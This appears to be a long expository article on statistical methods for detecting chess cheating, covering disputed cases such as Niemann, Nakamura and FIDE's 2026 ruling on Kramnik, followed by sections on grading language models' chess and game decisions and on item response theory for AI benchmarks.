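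Suppose an honest player matches the engine on 50% of moves and an assisted player on 60%. The bettor starts with $1 and multiplies the money by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, after each match and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, after each miss. Against an honest player, the average multiplier is 1, so the bettor expects no profit. Against an assisted player, the money typically grows by about 2% per move and reaches $100 after about 230 moves. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that betting with such ratios is equivalent to Abraham Wald's older sequential probability ratio test without its lower limit for accepting the hypothesis.

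If the bettor had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100 against an honest player, stopping there would produce an average fortune of more than $1, and the game would not be fair. Flagging a player when the fortune reaches $100 therefore limits the chance of ever flagging an honest player to 1%. The limit holds however many games the player plays and however often an official checks. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes how medical statisticians can monitor a clinical trial in the same way, updating the fortune as patients enrol.

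Turk and Polson make one bet per game instead of one per move. They compare the game's six Lévy areas with those of 800 simulated honest games and calculate p, the chance that an honest game would look at least as unusual. A formula then turns p into a multiplier for the fortune, which is 0.64 for a typical game (p = 0.5) and 4.45 for a game with p = 0.01. With only 800 games for comparison, p cannot fall much below 1 in 800, so no single game can multiply the fortune by more than about 18.

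In one simulated match with heavy assistance, the fortune was $2.55 after three games. The fourth game was as unusual as the scale allows and raised it to $45.25. Five ordinary games then reduced it to $9.73, but game 10 was also very unusual and raised it to $172.64, so the test flagged the player.

The 1% limit applies to each player separately, so a site that monitors 10,000 honest players could still flag up to 100 of them. Turk and Polson suggest averaging the players' fortunes, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 1% for the whole group if everyone is honest. But one player's fortune must reach nearly $1 million to bring the average of 10,000 fortunes to $100. At the growth rate they report for heavy assistance, reaching $1 million takes about 44 games, compared with about 15 to reach $100.

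Being able to stop at any time can also reduce a test's power. Ramdas and Wang explain that the usual e-values maximise the fortune's growth rate rather than the chance of crossing a particular threshold, so they may detect fewer real cases than an ordinary test. But after an inconclusive tournament, an official can decide to watch the player in another one and multiply the two e-values. Combining ordinary p-values this way is difficult because the decision to collect more data depended on the first result.

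### How many assisted moves the test can catch

All of Turk and Polson's results come from simulated numbers, not from chess games. Each simulated game has 40 moves by the player. In the main simulation, the quality of a move is

q_t = (1 − θ) × (−c_t) + θ × 1.4 × c_(t−1) + noise

where θ sets the amount of help. When θ is 0, quality falls as the current position becomes harder. When θ is 1, quality rises with the difficulty of the previous position. The delay that the test looks for is therefore built into the data.

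With θ at 0.7, the test flagged 98% of assisted players within 60 games, half of them by game 14. The 60-game rate was 46% with θ at 0.5 and 2.5% with θ at 0.3. The test flagged none of 400 honest players.

A second simulation is easier to relate to actual cheating. The player takes help on a fixed number of moves per game, always just after the hardest positions, and plays honestly otherwise. The next table gives the power to detect this help over 40 games.

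| Assisted moves per 40-move game | Share of moves | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | up to 12.5% | almost none |
| 8 | 20% | 0.15 |
| 12 | 30% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 50% | 1.00 |

Even with the delay built in, the test has almost no power to detect help on just the one or two moves per game that helped so much in Keren's experiment. Turk and Polson warn against treating the absence of a flag as evidence of innocence. The share of substituted answers also matters when auditors check whether an AI service sometimes uses another model, although *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a betting test can detect substitution when it affects 30% of answers.

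Counting total matches could work much better than the order-aware test against a cheater who doesn't try to hide the extra matches. Under the nine-game example's assumptions, five assisted moves in each of 40 games would add about 133 matches to a total with a standard deviation of about 20, giving a z of 6.7 before the correction for dependence. The order-aware test is most useful when the cheater deliberately plays worse on other moves to keep the total normal.

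Turk and Polson simulated help on only a few moves, starting with honest games whose accuracy resembled that of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. They left the difficulty of the positions unchanged but rearranged the quality of the moves to fit the pattern their statistic detects. The average loss stayed at 4.27 centipawns, the match rate at 47.2% and the z-score at −1.05. The z-score therefore could not separate the two sets of games, while the sequential test flagged 61% of the simulated cheaters within 40 games.

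This shows that totals can miss a pattern, but it is a strange way to cheat because the player's average loss is no lower than before. To benefit the player, the help must come at moments that matter more for the result than the engine's values suggest. Such rearrangements are also not always possible in real positions, because a move with the required loss may not exist.

Another simulation compared the two approaches. Each figure is the chance that a random assisted game looks more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

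| Type of cheating | Totals | Order-aware test | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Selective help with unchanged totals | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

Each approach misses the cheating that the other catches. Combining them costs little accuracy in either case, and Turk and Polson recommend the combination.

The test flagged only one of 300 simulated honest players with Carlsen's accuracy, and none of 400 modelled on Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster accused over a long winning streak. These results may understate the false positive rate for real players, because the simulated players had no built-in tendency to play better just after a hard position. A real player who thinks for ten minutes about a difficult position may also work out the next few moves, and then play them accurately without help.

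The 1% limit also requires the comparison games to represent the player's current honest play, so a wrong baseline can cause false positives here, as it does with the z-score. Turk and Polson acknowledge this problem and note that fatigue or momentum can make one game depend on another. As a next step, they propose tests on public databases of real games, with assisted games added so that researchers know which ones involved help.

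## Disputed accusations and false positives in chess

Most public accusations of cheating in chess begin with a statistic that looks too good, such as a high rate of matching a chess engine's moves or a long winning streak. The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest players produce similar statistics, and on how many games, players and statistics the accuser searched before finding it.

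### Forced moves in the 2006 title match

During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of using a computer. Kramnik had been going to the bathroom unusually often, and the team claimed that more than 80% of his moves in the second game matched the engine Rybka. According to ChessBase (2022), Regan confirmed the match rate but found that many of the moves were practically forced and that the rate was normal without them.

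Forced moves can raise the rate at which a player matches the engine. If 20 of a player's 40 moves are forced, and the player matches the engine on all of those and 60% of the others, the player matches it on 32 of 40 moves, or 80%. Kramnik went on to win the match, and Regan soon began building the software that FIDE now relies on.

### Accusations that proved correct

Statistics have also supported accusations that turned out to be true. Sébastien Feller, a French grandmaster rated about 2650, denied cheating, but his accomplice confessed, according to Time magazine. Regan describes the statistical evidence in a comment on *Cheating at Chess* (Lipton, 2022), a post by his co-blogger. An early version of the test covered only 71 of Feller's moves, from four games out of nine, and gave a combined z-score well above 2.50, the level FIDE accepts as support for other evidence. Regan cites this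 against critics who think the method can't work on players rated above 2600. But the score is independent support only if Regan chose those four games for reasons other than the moves, because picking the best four games out of nine would raise almost anyone's score.

The Latvian-Czech grandmaster Igors Rausis confessed to cheating in 2019. Time reports that he confessed when confronted with Regan's data, but officials had also found a phone in a toilet he had used during a tournament. The case of the Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov is less settled. Regan's analysis supported the accusations against him, but Ivanov denied them and no accomplice confessed.

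In a more recent case, physical evidence came first. In October 2024 the news site Chessdom reported that the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko had been caught with a phone at a Spanish team event. FIDE later revoked his title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

These cases can't show how often a high z-score wrongly suggests cheating. Finding a phone or getting a confession can confirm that a player cheated, but an honest player with a high score has no similar way to confirm their innocence, so false positives remain among the unresolved cases. This is one reason to want other evidence before punishing anyone. FIDE's managing director told Time that, as of November 2022, the federation had never penalised a player for cheating based on statistics alone.

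### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day and posted a cryptic tweet that many people took as an accusation of cheating. Two weeks later he played Niemann online and resigned after one move. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in online games when he was 12 and 16, but said he had not cheated since.

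Carlsen had offered no statistical evidence. Regan had been monitoring the tournament daily and, at the organisers' request, also analysed Niemann's recent games. He found that Niemann had played more aggressively than the others but within the range expected for his rating. Regan told Time that this did not exonerate Niemann. ChessBase reported the result more strongly, saying that Regan had checked two years of Niemann's online and in-person games and found no reason whatsoever to suspect him. Niemann's results also varied between good and bad events as would be expected of an honest player.

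Two of the amateur arguments against Niemann show how a suspicious pattern can have an ordinary explanation. One was based on his win at the Capablanca Memorial in Cuba. Regan found that Niemann's moves there were about as accurate as his rating predicted, while his opponents had played worse than expected. A rating based on results would not have distinguished better play by Niemann from worse play by his opponents. Other amateurs compared his results in events that broadcast their games live, where an accomplice could follow the moves, with his results in events that did not. Regan had not separated the two kinds of event. He argued that his data, if biased at all, contained too many broadcast games, because those are easier to obtain, and that the data still looked normal. This reasonably answers the charge that he had missed the suspicious games, but it does not directly compare the two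 groups.

On 4 October 2022, Chess.com released a report alleging that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games from 2020 or earlier, including some for prize money. Chess.com could draw on evidence beyond the moves, such as thinking times and window switching, and it cited Niemann's own admissions. In some cases, it also cited Regan as an independent authority. The report did not claim to prove that Niemann had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game.

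Regan's and Chess.com's conclusions are compatible, though people on both sides treated the two as rivals. Regan's finding of normal play mainly covered games played after those in Chess.com's report. He largely endorsed that report, and complained that Niemann's lawyers had stretched his statements to suggest otherwise. A player can cheat online as a teenager and play honestly in later tournaments. Someone who has cheated is more likely to cheat later than a player with a clean record, but past cheating is not evidence about any particular game.

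Neither analysis could settle what happened in the game that started the dispute. Regan usually needs at least four games to find a pattern, and strong players occasionally match the engine on every move of a game. If Niemann had received a single hint against Carlsen, his moves would probably have looked normal.

Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for defamation, asking for $100 million. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023, and the parties settled that August without any court ruling on the statistics. Chess.com let Niemann play on its site again but stood by its report, and Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game.

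In December 2023, FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or unfounded accusation. Khaled Arfa, who chaired the panel in a later case, described Carlsen's case as an intermediate situation, in which a player has sufficient grounds for suspicion but an inquiry finds that nobody cheated.

### Engine correlation

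The most widely shared statistics used to accuse Niemann of cheating came from ChessBase's Let's Check feature, which collects users' engine analysis on a shared server. Its "engine correlation" is the share of a player's moves that match the first choice of any engine in that collection. Popular videos pointed out that several of Niemann's games scored 100%.

Different users contribute different engines, running for different lengths of time. A move counts as a match if any of them chose it, so each new engine gives the player another chance to match. Strong engines disagree in more than a quarter of positions, so these extra chances noticeably inflate the player's match rate.

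Suppose an honest player has a 55% chance of matching one particular engine on each move, and a 75% chance of matching at least one engine in the collection. Over 25 relevant moves, the chance of a perfect score is 0.55^25, or about 1 in 3 million, with the single engine, and 0.75^25, or about 1 in 1,300, with the collection. These percentages are illustrative, but they show that pooling engines can make a perfect score thousands of times more likely. Someone who searches hundreds of games this way has a fair chance of finding a perfect score.

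The scores are also hard to compare between players, because games differ in how many engines have analysed them. People analyse a game more when they suspect cheating, which can raise its score. Regan's test avoids this by fixing the engine and settings in advance.

### Nakamura's winning streak

In 2023, Kramnik drew attention to an online blitz streak in which Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time US champion, scored 45.5 points out of 46. He called for an investigation but did not openly accuse Nakamura of cheating. The dispute was about results rather than moves, but evaluating a streak, like evaluating a high match rate, depends on how likely it was and how many chances it had to occur.

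Chess.com's chief executive asked the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal to look into this and supplied the results of 293,047 games by seven top players. Rosenthal (2025), in *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, first fitted a version of the Elo formula to these games. If White is rated D points above Black, White's expected score is

S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(D + 18)/381))

The 18 is the advantage of moving first, in rating points. A streak also depends on how much of the expected score comes from draws, so Rosenthal fitted a formula for the chance of a draw:

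P(draw) = 0.120 × e^(−((D + 19)/417)²)

White's chance of winning is then S minus half the chance of a draw.

*A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites an average gap of 366 rating points between Nakamura and his opponents. For a gap of that size in every game, Rosenthal's formulas give Nakamura about an 87% chance of winning each game and a 6% chance of drawing. His chance of winning at least 45 of 46 games without losing any is then about 0.8%, or 1 in 130.

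A streak this good would be fairly surprising if Nakamura had played only 46 games, but Rosenthal counted 57,421 between January 2014 and July 2024. If he played 4,600 games against such opponents, divided into a hundred separate blocks of 46, the chance of at least one streak this good would be better than even. Including overlapping blocks would raise the chance further. On one day in 2018, Nakamura won 116 games in a row against opponents whose average rating was 1,491 points below his.

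Rosenthal uses coin tosses to explain why the number of games matters. The chance of getting 12 heads in 12 tosses is 1 in 4,096. But when he simulated 10,000 tosses a thousand times, 69.8% of the simulations contained a run of at least 12 heads.

Streaks would be more common still if a win made the next win more likely. Rosenthal checked this by subtracting the score Nakamura's rating predicted from his actual score in each game, and comparing the differences from one game to the next. He found almost no correlation, so he treated the games as independent given the players' ratings. He concluded that Nakamura's streaks were well within what chance would produce.

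Kramnik also asked why Nakamura had 21 long streaks when Carlsen had only one over the same period. According to the University of Toronto's *The math behind the moves*, Carlsen had played only 5,104 games, so one would expect Nakamura to have about 11 times as many streaks based on the number of games alone. Nakamura's opponents were also much weaker than Carlsen's.

Chess.com runs these events, so it had an interest in the answer, but other researchers reached similar conclusions. The grandmaster and economist David Smerdon later applied Kramnik's parameters to the site's top 50 blitz players and also found that their streaks were normal.

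Rosenthal's method predicts Nakamura's scores from his Chess.com rating, which comes from the same games. If he had received help all along, his rating would have risen until his results looked normal for it, and analyzing more games would not fix this problem. The method can therefore show that a streak is unsurprising for a player with that rating, but not that the player earned the rating honestly. Showing that requires separate evidence, such as Nakamura's in-person play, where he has long been among the best in the world.

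### How the Bayesian estimate depends on its assumptions

Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024), in *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, instead calculated the probability that Nakamura was innocent given the streak, and got about 99.6%. According to ChessBase's *Did a US chess champion cheat?*, the two main inputs were a chance of just under 3% that an honest Nakamura would produce the streak, and Viswanathan Anand's estimate that about one online game in 10,000 involved cheating.

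The result can be reproduced by assuming that a cheater would be certain to produce the streak and an honest player would have a 2.8% chance. The odds of innocence then fall from 9,999 to 1 to 9,999 × 0.028, or about 280 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. The streak is evidence against Nakamura, since it makes cheating about 36 times as likely as before, but he still looks innocent because cheating was so unlikely to begin with.

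Chicago Booth, the business school where Polson teaches, reports that Maharaj and colleagues also repeated the calculation assuming higher rates of cheating. The probability of innocence was around 98% if one game in 1,500 involved cheating, and lower if one in 500 did. The first two columns of probabilities below extend the calculation to other rates and to the 0.8% chance from Rosenthal's formulas. The last column assumes that an honest Nakamura was bound to have such a streak at some point.

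| Assumed rate of cheating | Streak has a 2.8% chance | Streak has a 0.8% chance | Streak was bound to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,500 | 98% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 93% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 73% | 44% | 99% |

In the first two columns, the probability of innocence depends heavily on the assumed rate of cheating. Regan's estimate that one player in 50 to 100 cheats online would make the case look uncertain, although it describes online players in general, not an elite grandmaster with a lot to lose. In the last column, the streak is no evidence, so the probability of innocence doesn't change.

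The last column is closest to the truth, because Kramnik chose the streak for being unusual. Maharaj and colleagues had argued that analysing a selected streak was legitimate under the likelihood principle, which holds that the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes those data. Bayesian Spectacles replies that the principle does not permit discarding the rest of the data. A fair coin tossed many times will produce some runs of five or more tails, but each run will look unlikely for a fair coin if the other tosses are discarded. The 99.6% figure therefore supports Nakamura, but the calculation behind it overstates the streak as evidence against him.

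Analysing every game would fix the selection problem but might not reveal much. Without cheating, Nakamura would win about 87% of games against opponents this weak. Even if a cheater won every time, each win would multiply the odds of cheating by only about 1.14. The quality of his moves is better evidence, and Regan found no sign of cheating in Nakamura's games from Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament for titled players.

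### FIDE's ruling on Kramnik

Kramnik continued to publish statistics about other players, including the Czech grandmaster David Navara and the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky. In May 2024 he posted a list of 12 top players under a heading that called the tournament "Cheating Tuesdays". He often presented figures without a conclusion and invited readers to draw their own. Navara later described panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky's friends said the allegations had deeply distressed him. He died in October 2025, at 29. FIDE's Fair Play Commission mentioned his death in its complaint without suggesting that Kramnik had caused it.

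A panel of FIDE's ethics commission ruled on the complaints in *Case no. 12/2025* (3 July 2026). The Fair Play Commission had asked Regan, Smerdon and the chess statistician Jeff Sonas to review the methods behind Kramnik's posts, and also used Rosenthal's work. The experts identified three main statistics: winning streaks, move accuracy and performance ratings. They considered the last two unreliable as proof of misconduct. Regan also found no evidence of cheating in Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games.

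Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him. He said he looked for "overperforming" streaks, where a player does better than expected, not winning streaks. He also said that every detection system uses accuracy, and that what matters is how it is used. Both points are reasonable, but he had not fully disclosed his method and had refused to answer the Fair Play Commission's questions. Looking for overperforming streaks also does not avoid the selection problem, since anyone who plays enough games will have some. The panel noted that the method inevitably singled out people who play long sessions while streaming.

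The panel concluded that the experts could not prove Kramnik's system unreliable, because they had seen only parts of it. The majority still found his accusations unjustified and reckless. These findings are consistent because an accuser needs to know how often a test flags honest players, and can learn very little about that from outsiders' failure to disprove a test they cannot check. The panel also held that even a scientifically reliable system would not excuse bullying, and that statistics may justify a private inquiry but not a public accusation.

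The majority also found that general concern about online cheating, however well founded, was not sufficient grounds for accusing a particular player. It found that repeatedly publishing suspicious figures next to a player's name could amount to an accusation, even if it was never stated explicitly. The panel observed that none of the people behind other detection systems, including Regan's, published named results in this way.

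Arfa, the panel's chair, disagreed about the accusations, arguing that publishing statistics was not itself an accusation, just as Carlsen's withdrawal from a tournament had not been. He added that incomplete information could not refute Kramnik's method, and that Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion because other top players had complained about cheating in Titled Tuesday or about Naroditsky. But these complaints were mostly about the event as a whole, and a rival's remark does not show how often an honest player would produce the same statistics.

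The panel unanimously found that Kramnik had engaged in cyberbullying and failed as a role model. It banned him from FIDE competitions for two years, with the second year suspended if he commits no further breach during a three-year probation, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The panel cleared him of several other charges, including harming FIDE's reputation.

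Kramnik said he was being punished for "raising legitimate concerns", according to World Chess. He announced an appeal a week after the decision and alleged procedural violations (Алешин, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). On 16 July he said he had appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (Life.ru, 2026, *Крамник оспорил в CAS свою годовую дисквалификацию за нарушение этики*).

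### Missed cheaters and false accusations

Many strong players complain that statistical tests miss too many cheaters. Grandmaster Fabiano Caruana said he took Regan's analysis with "a large grain of salt" because he knew of a cheater it had missed. Grandmaster Evgeny Gleizerov called such algorithms a smokescreen, because they catch crude cheaters while careful ones can get a normal result and appear innocent. A careful cheater could consult an engine only occasionally, or play its fourth or fifth choice of move.

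Regan told Time that it was fair to lament the test's lack of sensitivity, but said he could generally catch someone who cheats three times a game over nine games. That seems optimistic for the match test alone. Under the assumptions used earlier for a nine-game tournament, three assisted moves a game would raise the z-score by only about 2.2 on average, far below the level FIDE requires when there is no other evidence.

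Regan defends the high thresholds by pointing to the standard of proof. In his comment on Lipton's post, he disputes Caruana's claim that the test had "exonerated" the player in question. He explains that the sports court's standard of "comfortable satisfaction" is stricter than the balance of probability, so some players who are more likely than not to have cheated cannot be punished on the evidence. If officials banned everyone with a 90% probability of having cheated, about one in ten of those they banned would be honest.

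Richard Smith, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, described the same trade-off to Time, saying that too high a threshold lets real cheaters escape and too low a threshold produces far too many false accusations. He considered Regan's approach sound and fairly conservative, although the method had not been formally peer-reviewed.

Undetected cheating also harms honest players, who lose prizes to cheaters and come under suspicion themselves when nobody trusts the results. Caruana, for example, said he had lost respect for Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating. But lowering the threshold for accusations would not necessarily restore trust, because more honest players would be accused too.

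Better evidence can reduce both false accusations and missed cheating. Officials can search players and delay broadcasts. A reader of Lipton's post also proposed airport-style scanners or a playing area that blocks radio signals. Such measures can catch or stop a cheater who needs only one hint per game, without anyone having to judge whether a brilliant move was too good.

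## Rating language models one decision at a time

A language model playing chess meets all the requirements of the methods described so far, so researchers can grade its moves the same way they grade a person's.

### Language models at the chessboard

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models at chess. On each turn, a model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. Every model first played 30 games as Black against an opponent that moved at random. For a few models, *LLM Chess* also used Stockfish to grade each move by how much it lowered the model's chance of winning, as estimated by the Lichess curve. A drop of at least 30 percentage points is a blunder, 20 to 30 is a mistake, and 10 to 20 is an inaccuracy.

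| Type of move | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini, low effort | o4-mini, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunder | 31.3% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistake | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Inaccuracy | 13.4% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Engine's best move | 4.1% | 10.8% | 19.5% |

The o4-mini model reasons before it answers, with an adjustable level of effort, while GPT-4.1-mini does not. More reasoning clearly reduced the number of blunders. But a random opponent soon has a lost position, and the Lichess curve penalizes mistakes less when a player is far ahead. A model that is ten pawns ahead can lose five pawns of that advantage and commit only an inaccuracy. The many easy wins also make the last row hard to compare with the 43–56% match rates of rated players, because studies of human games usually leave out such one-sided positions.

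The strongest models also played the engine Dragon 1 at several fixed levels. Kolasani and colleagues then found the rating at which the Elo formula predicts each model's actual score. The highest rating was 758, for OpenAI's o3 at low effort.

Language models have since become much stronger at chess. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games against eight engines. They also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and 1,000 puzzles, and counted how often a model's move did not lower its expected win rate by 10% or more.

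| Model | Rating on the Lichess scale | Sound moves, ordinary positions | Sound moves, puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 53.5% |

QUEEN, a specialised system that connects a chess network to a small language model, has a rating close to 2730, the Lichess median for grandmasters. The other three are general-purpose models, tested at high reasoning effort. The test did not include the newer GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

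The four models rank in the same order by games and by single moves, but neither measure clearly separates Gemini-3.1-Pro from GPT-5.6-Sol. The error formula in *LLM Chess* gives a rating from 32 games a 95% margin of at least 120 points either way. The gap between them of 2.2 percentage points on ordinary positions is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two samples are independent.

QUEEN's lead is much clearer over a whole game. If every position were as hard as the ordinary ones and errors were independent, QUEEN would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 31% of games, and Gemini-3.1-Pro in about 1%.

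The 2025 and 2026 ratings are not directly comparable, since one set follows Chess.com's scale and the other Lichess's. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) explains that an Elo rating is calibrated to one pool of players, so an 1800 in one pool may not equal an 1800 in another. Still, the best general-purpose model gained more than 1,400 points, which is probably more than a difference in scale can explain.

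### Illegal moves and unfamiliar positions

Language models have often lost chess games by failing to make a legal move, which people rarely do in serious play. Against an opponent that moves at random, models without a reasoning stage lost 72% of their games because they repeatedly gave invalid answers or never chose a move. Reasoning models lost 24% of their games this way, and the random opponent never checkmated any of them. DeepSeek-R1 won 23% of its games, drew 17% and lost 60%, with every loss due to invalid answers or a failure to move. Its score of 32% would rate it about 130 points below the random opponent.

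Results also depended on how the software presented the game. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73% in the standard setup and 97% when the software supplied the board and the legal moves directly, so that the model only had to choose a move. Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 62% to 37%.

The choice model can't account for these failures because it gives probabilities only to legal moves. An analyst could treat an illegal move as a lost game, ignore it, or let the model try again. Each rule would produce a different rating from the same answers.

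Skill can also vary greatly between kinds of position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, compared positions that models had probably seen in training with ones they had probably not. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
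- Intermediate positions came from ten random moves by each side, starting from the normal setup.
- Unfamiliar positions had pieces scattered over the board at random.

Stockfish graded the suggested moves, with losses capped at 1,000 centipawns. An illegal move, or an answer that the software could not read as a move, counted as a loss of 1,000. These are the results for two models at their lowest reasoning settings:

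| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| Intermediate | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Unfamiliar | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

The penalty for illegal moves accounts for much of the loss. Without it, the average loss in familiar positions is about 12 centipawns for Gemini and 13 for Claude, so the two chose almost equally good moves when they chose legal ones. Across all the positions, the software could not read 14.4% of Claude's answers as valid chess notation, and these answers make up nearly half of the moves counted as illegal. Pleiss and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they used a second notation that the models also supplied.

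More reasoning helped, but play was still worse in unfamiliar positions. GPT-5 at moderate effort lost an average of 12 centipawns in familiar positions and 299 in unfamiliar ones, even though it wrote about five times as much reasoning for the unfamiliar ones.

These averages probably exaggerate the loss of skill, because the unfamiliar positions are also harder to play and often lopsided, and raw centipawn loss does not correct for either. Even the specialised engine Leela Chess Zero's average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves stronger evidence, since the rules are the same in every position. They did not test people, but someone who knows the rules would be unlikely to break them in half of all strange positions.

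A single rating therefore describes a language model less well than it describes a person. A person's rating also covers only the kinds of position that arise in their games, but their skill usually carries over better to other kinds. An evaluator can instead report several scores. *ChessQA*, a benchmark by Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), has separate categories for the rules, common patterns, short calculations, judging positions and choosing a comment that fits a position. The models it tested had weaknesses in all five.

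### Games with hidden information

In chess, a player can safely make the best move every time, but in games with hidden information, the best strategy may be to choose randomly between several actions, in the right proportions.

Kuhn poker is a simple example. Two players each get one card from a three-card deck. Suppose the first player checks and the second player holds the lowest card. The second player can win only by bluffing. At equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the second player bluffs one time in three. If they always bluffed, the first player could profit by calling more often.

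Grading each action by its value, as in chess, would miss this error. Bluffing and checking have the same average value here against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, so a player who always bluffs would have zero loss. An evaluator also needs to know how often the player chooses each action.

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) graded almost 1.2 million decisions by three small language models in their main runs. The models played five games, including Kuhn poker and Liar's Dice, against four kinds of opponent. The reference player's strategies came from CFR+, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a strategy toward the actions that would have done better. These strategies were so close to equilibrium that even an ideal opponent could gain no more than 0.013% of a game's largest payoff by exploiting them.

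At each decision, Kingston and colleagues also asked the model, in a separate request, how likely it thought each possible hidden state was, such as the card the opponent held. They compared these stated probabilities with the correct ones for an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

If the correct probabilities are 50% and 50% and the model gives 75% and 25%, the distance is 0.25. The three models' average distances were between 0.25 and 0.29. They did better than if they had given every possibility equal probability, which would have produced a distance of about 0.35. But they did worse than if they had never updated the probabilities from the start of the game, which would have produced 0.17 to 0.23.

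In a second comparison, the models chose a best response to their own stated beliefs in 39–53% of cases, compared with 36–38% for random actions. In the games where a model's actions mostly responded to the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below chance.

Some models always made the same choice when they had the same options, regardless of the other information they were given. This happened in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the reference player varied its action and the test could detect whether the model did too. It was partly because Kingston and colleagues had set the models to always give their most likely answer. In a wider set of 46 combinations, which included cases where the reference player was constant too, adding a little randomness reduced the number with constant choices from 16 to 5.

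The mismatch between beliefs and actions may also come from the instructions. The model was told to assume an opponent it could not exploit when asked for its beliefs, but was given no description of the opponent when asked for an action. The equilibrium is also an imperfect standard against weak opponents. For example, one opponent always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards. A model that realised this would have moved further from the reference beliefs. The study shows that decision-level grading can work without a single best action, at least in games small enough for CFR+ to solve.

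### Item response theory

Most AI benchmarks consist of questions that are simply right or wrong. No engine gives a value to each possible answer, so an analyst cannot tell from the answers alone how hard a question was. Item response theory estimates difficulty from the results of many test-takers. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

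If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For a test-taker whose ability is one unit above the difficulty, P is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. A computer fits all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who answered what correctly.

When a is 1 for every question, this is the Rasch model. It is the Elo formula on a different scale, with the question in place of the opponent. One unit on the Rasch scale equals about 174 Elo points.

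Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, describe their chess model as "an extension of Rasch modeling" to questions with more than two possible scores. The main difference is that they use a chess engine's values for the available moves to determine how likely a player is to make a mistake, rather than estimating a difficulty for each position. They can therefore rate a player on positions that nobody else has faced, whereas item response theory normally needs many test-takers to answer a question first. Its difficulty estimates also depend on who those test-takers were, much as Elo ratings depend on the pool of players.

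Unlike a plain average, this method can compare models that answered different questions. Suppose one model gets 80% on questions of difficulty −1 and another gets 60% on questions of difficulty 1. With a equal to 1, ability is the difficulty plus ln(P/(1 − P)), which gives 0.39 for the first model and 1.41 for the second, so the second model is more capable despite its lower score.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to 172 language models and 22 datasets. This roughly halved the number of questions needed, on average, for a reliable estimate of a language model's ability. Part of the reduction can come from adaptive testing, which chooses each question according to the answers so far. The information from a Rasch question is P(1 − P), where P is the language model's probability of answering correctly, so a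 question is most useful when P is 50%. Truong and colleagues also trained a system to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so that many language models don't have to answer each new question to establish its difficulty.

They also tested whether one ability per model was enough. Given one correct and one incorrect answer left out of the fit, the Rasch model rated the correct one as more likely to be right 83% of the time. This rose to 87% with a separate ability for each dataset. A single ability per model therefore predicts answers fairly well across these benchmarks. But much of the accuracy came from knowing which questions were hard, so the 83% is weaker evidence for a single general ability than it appears.

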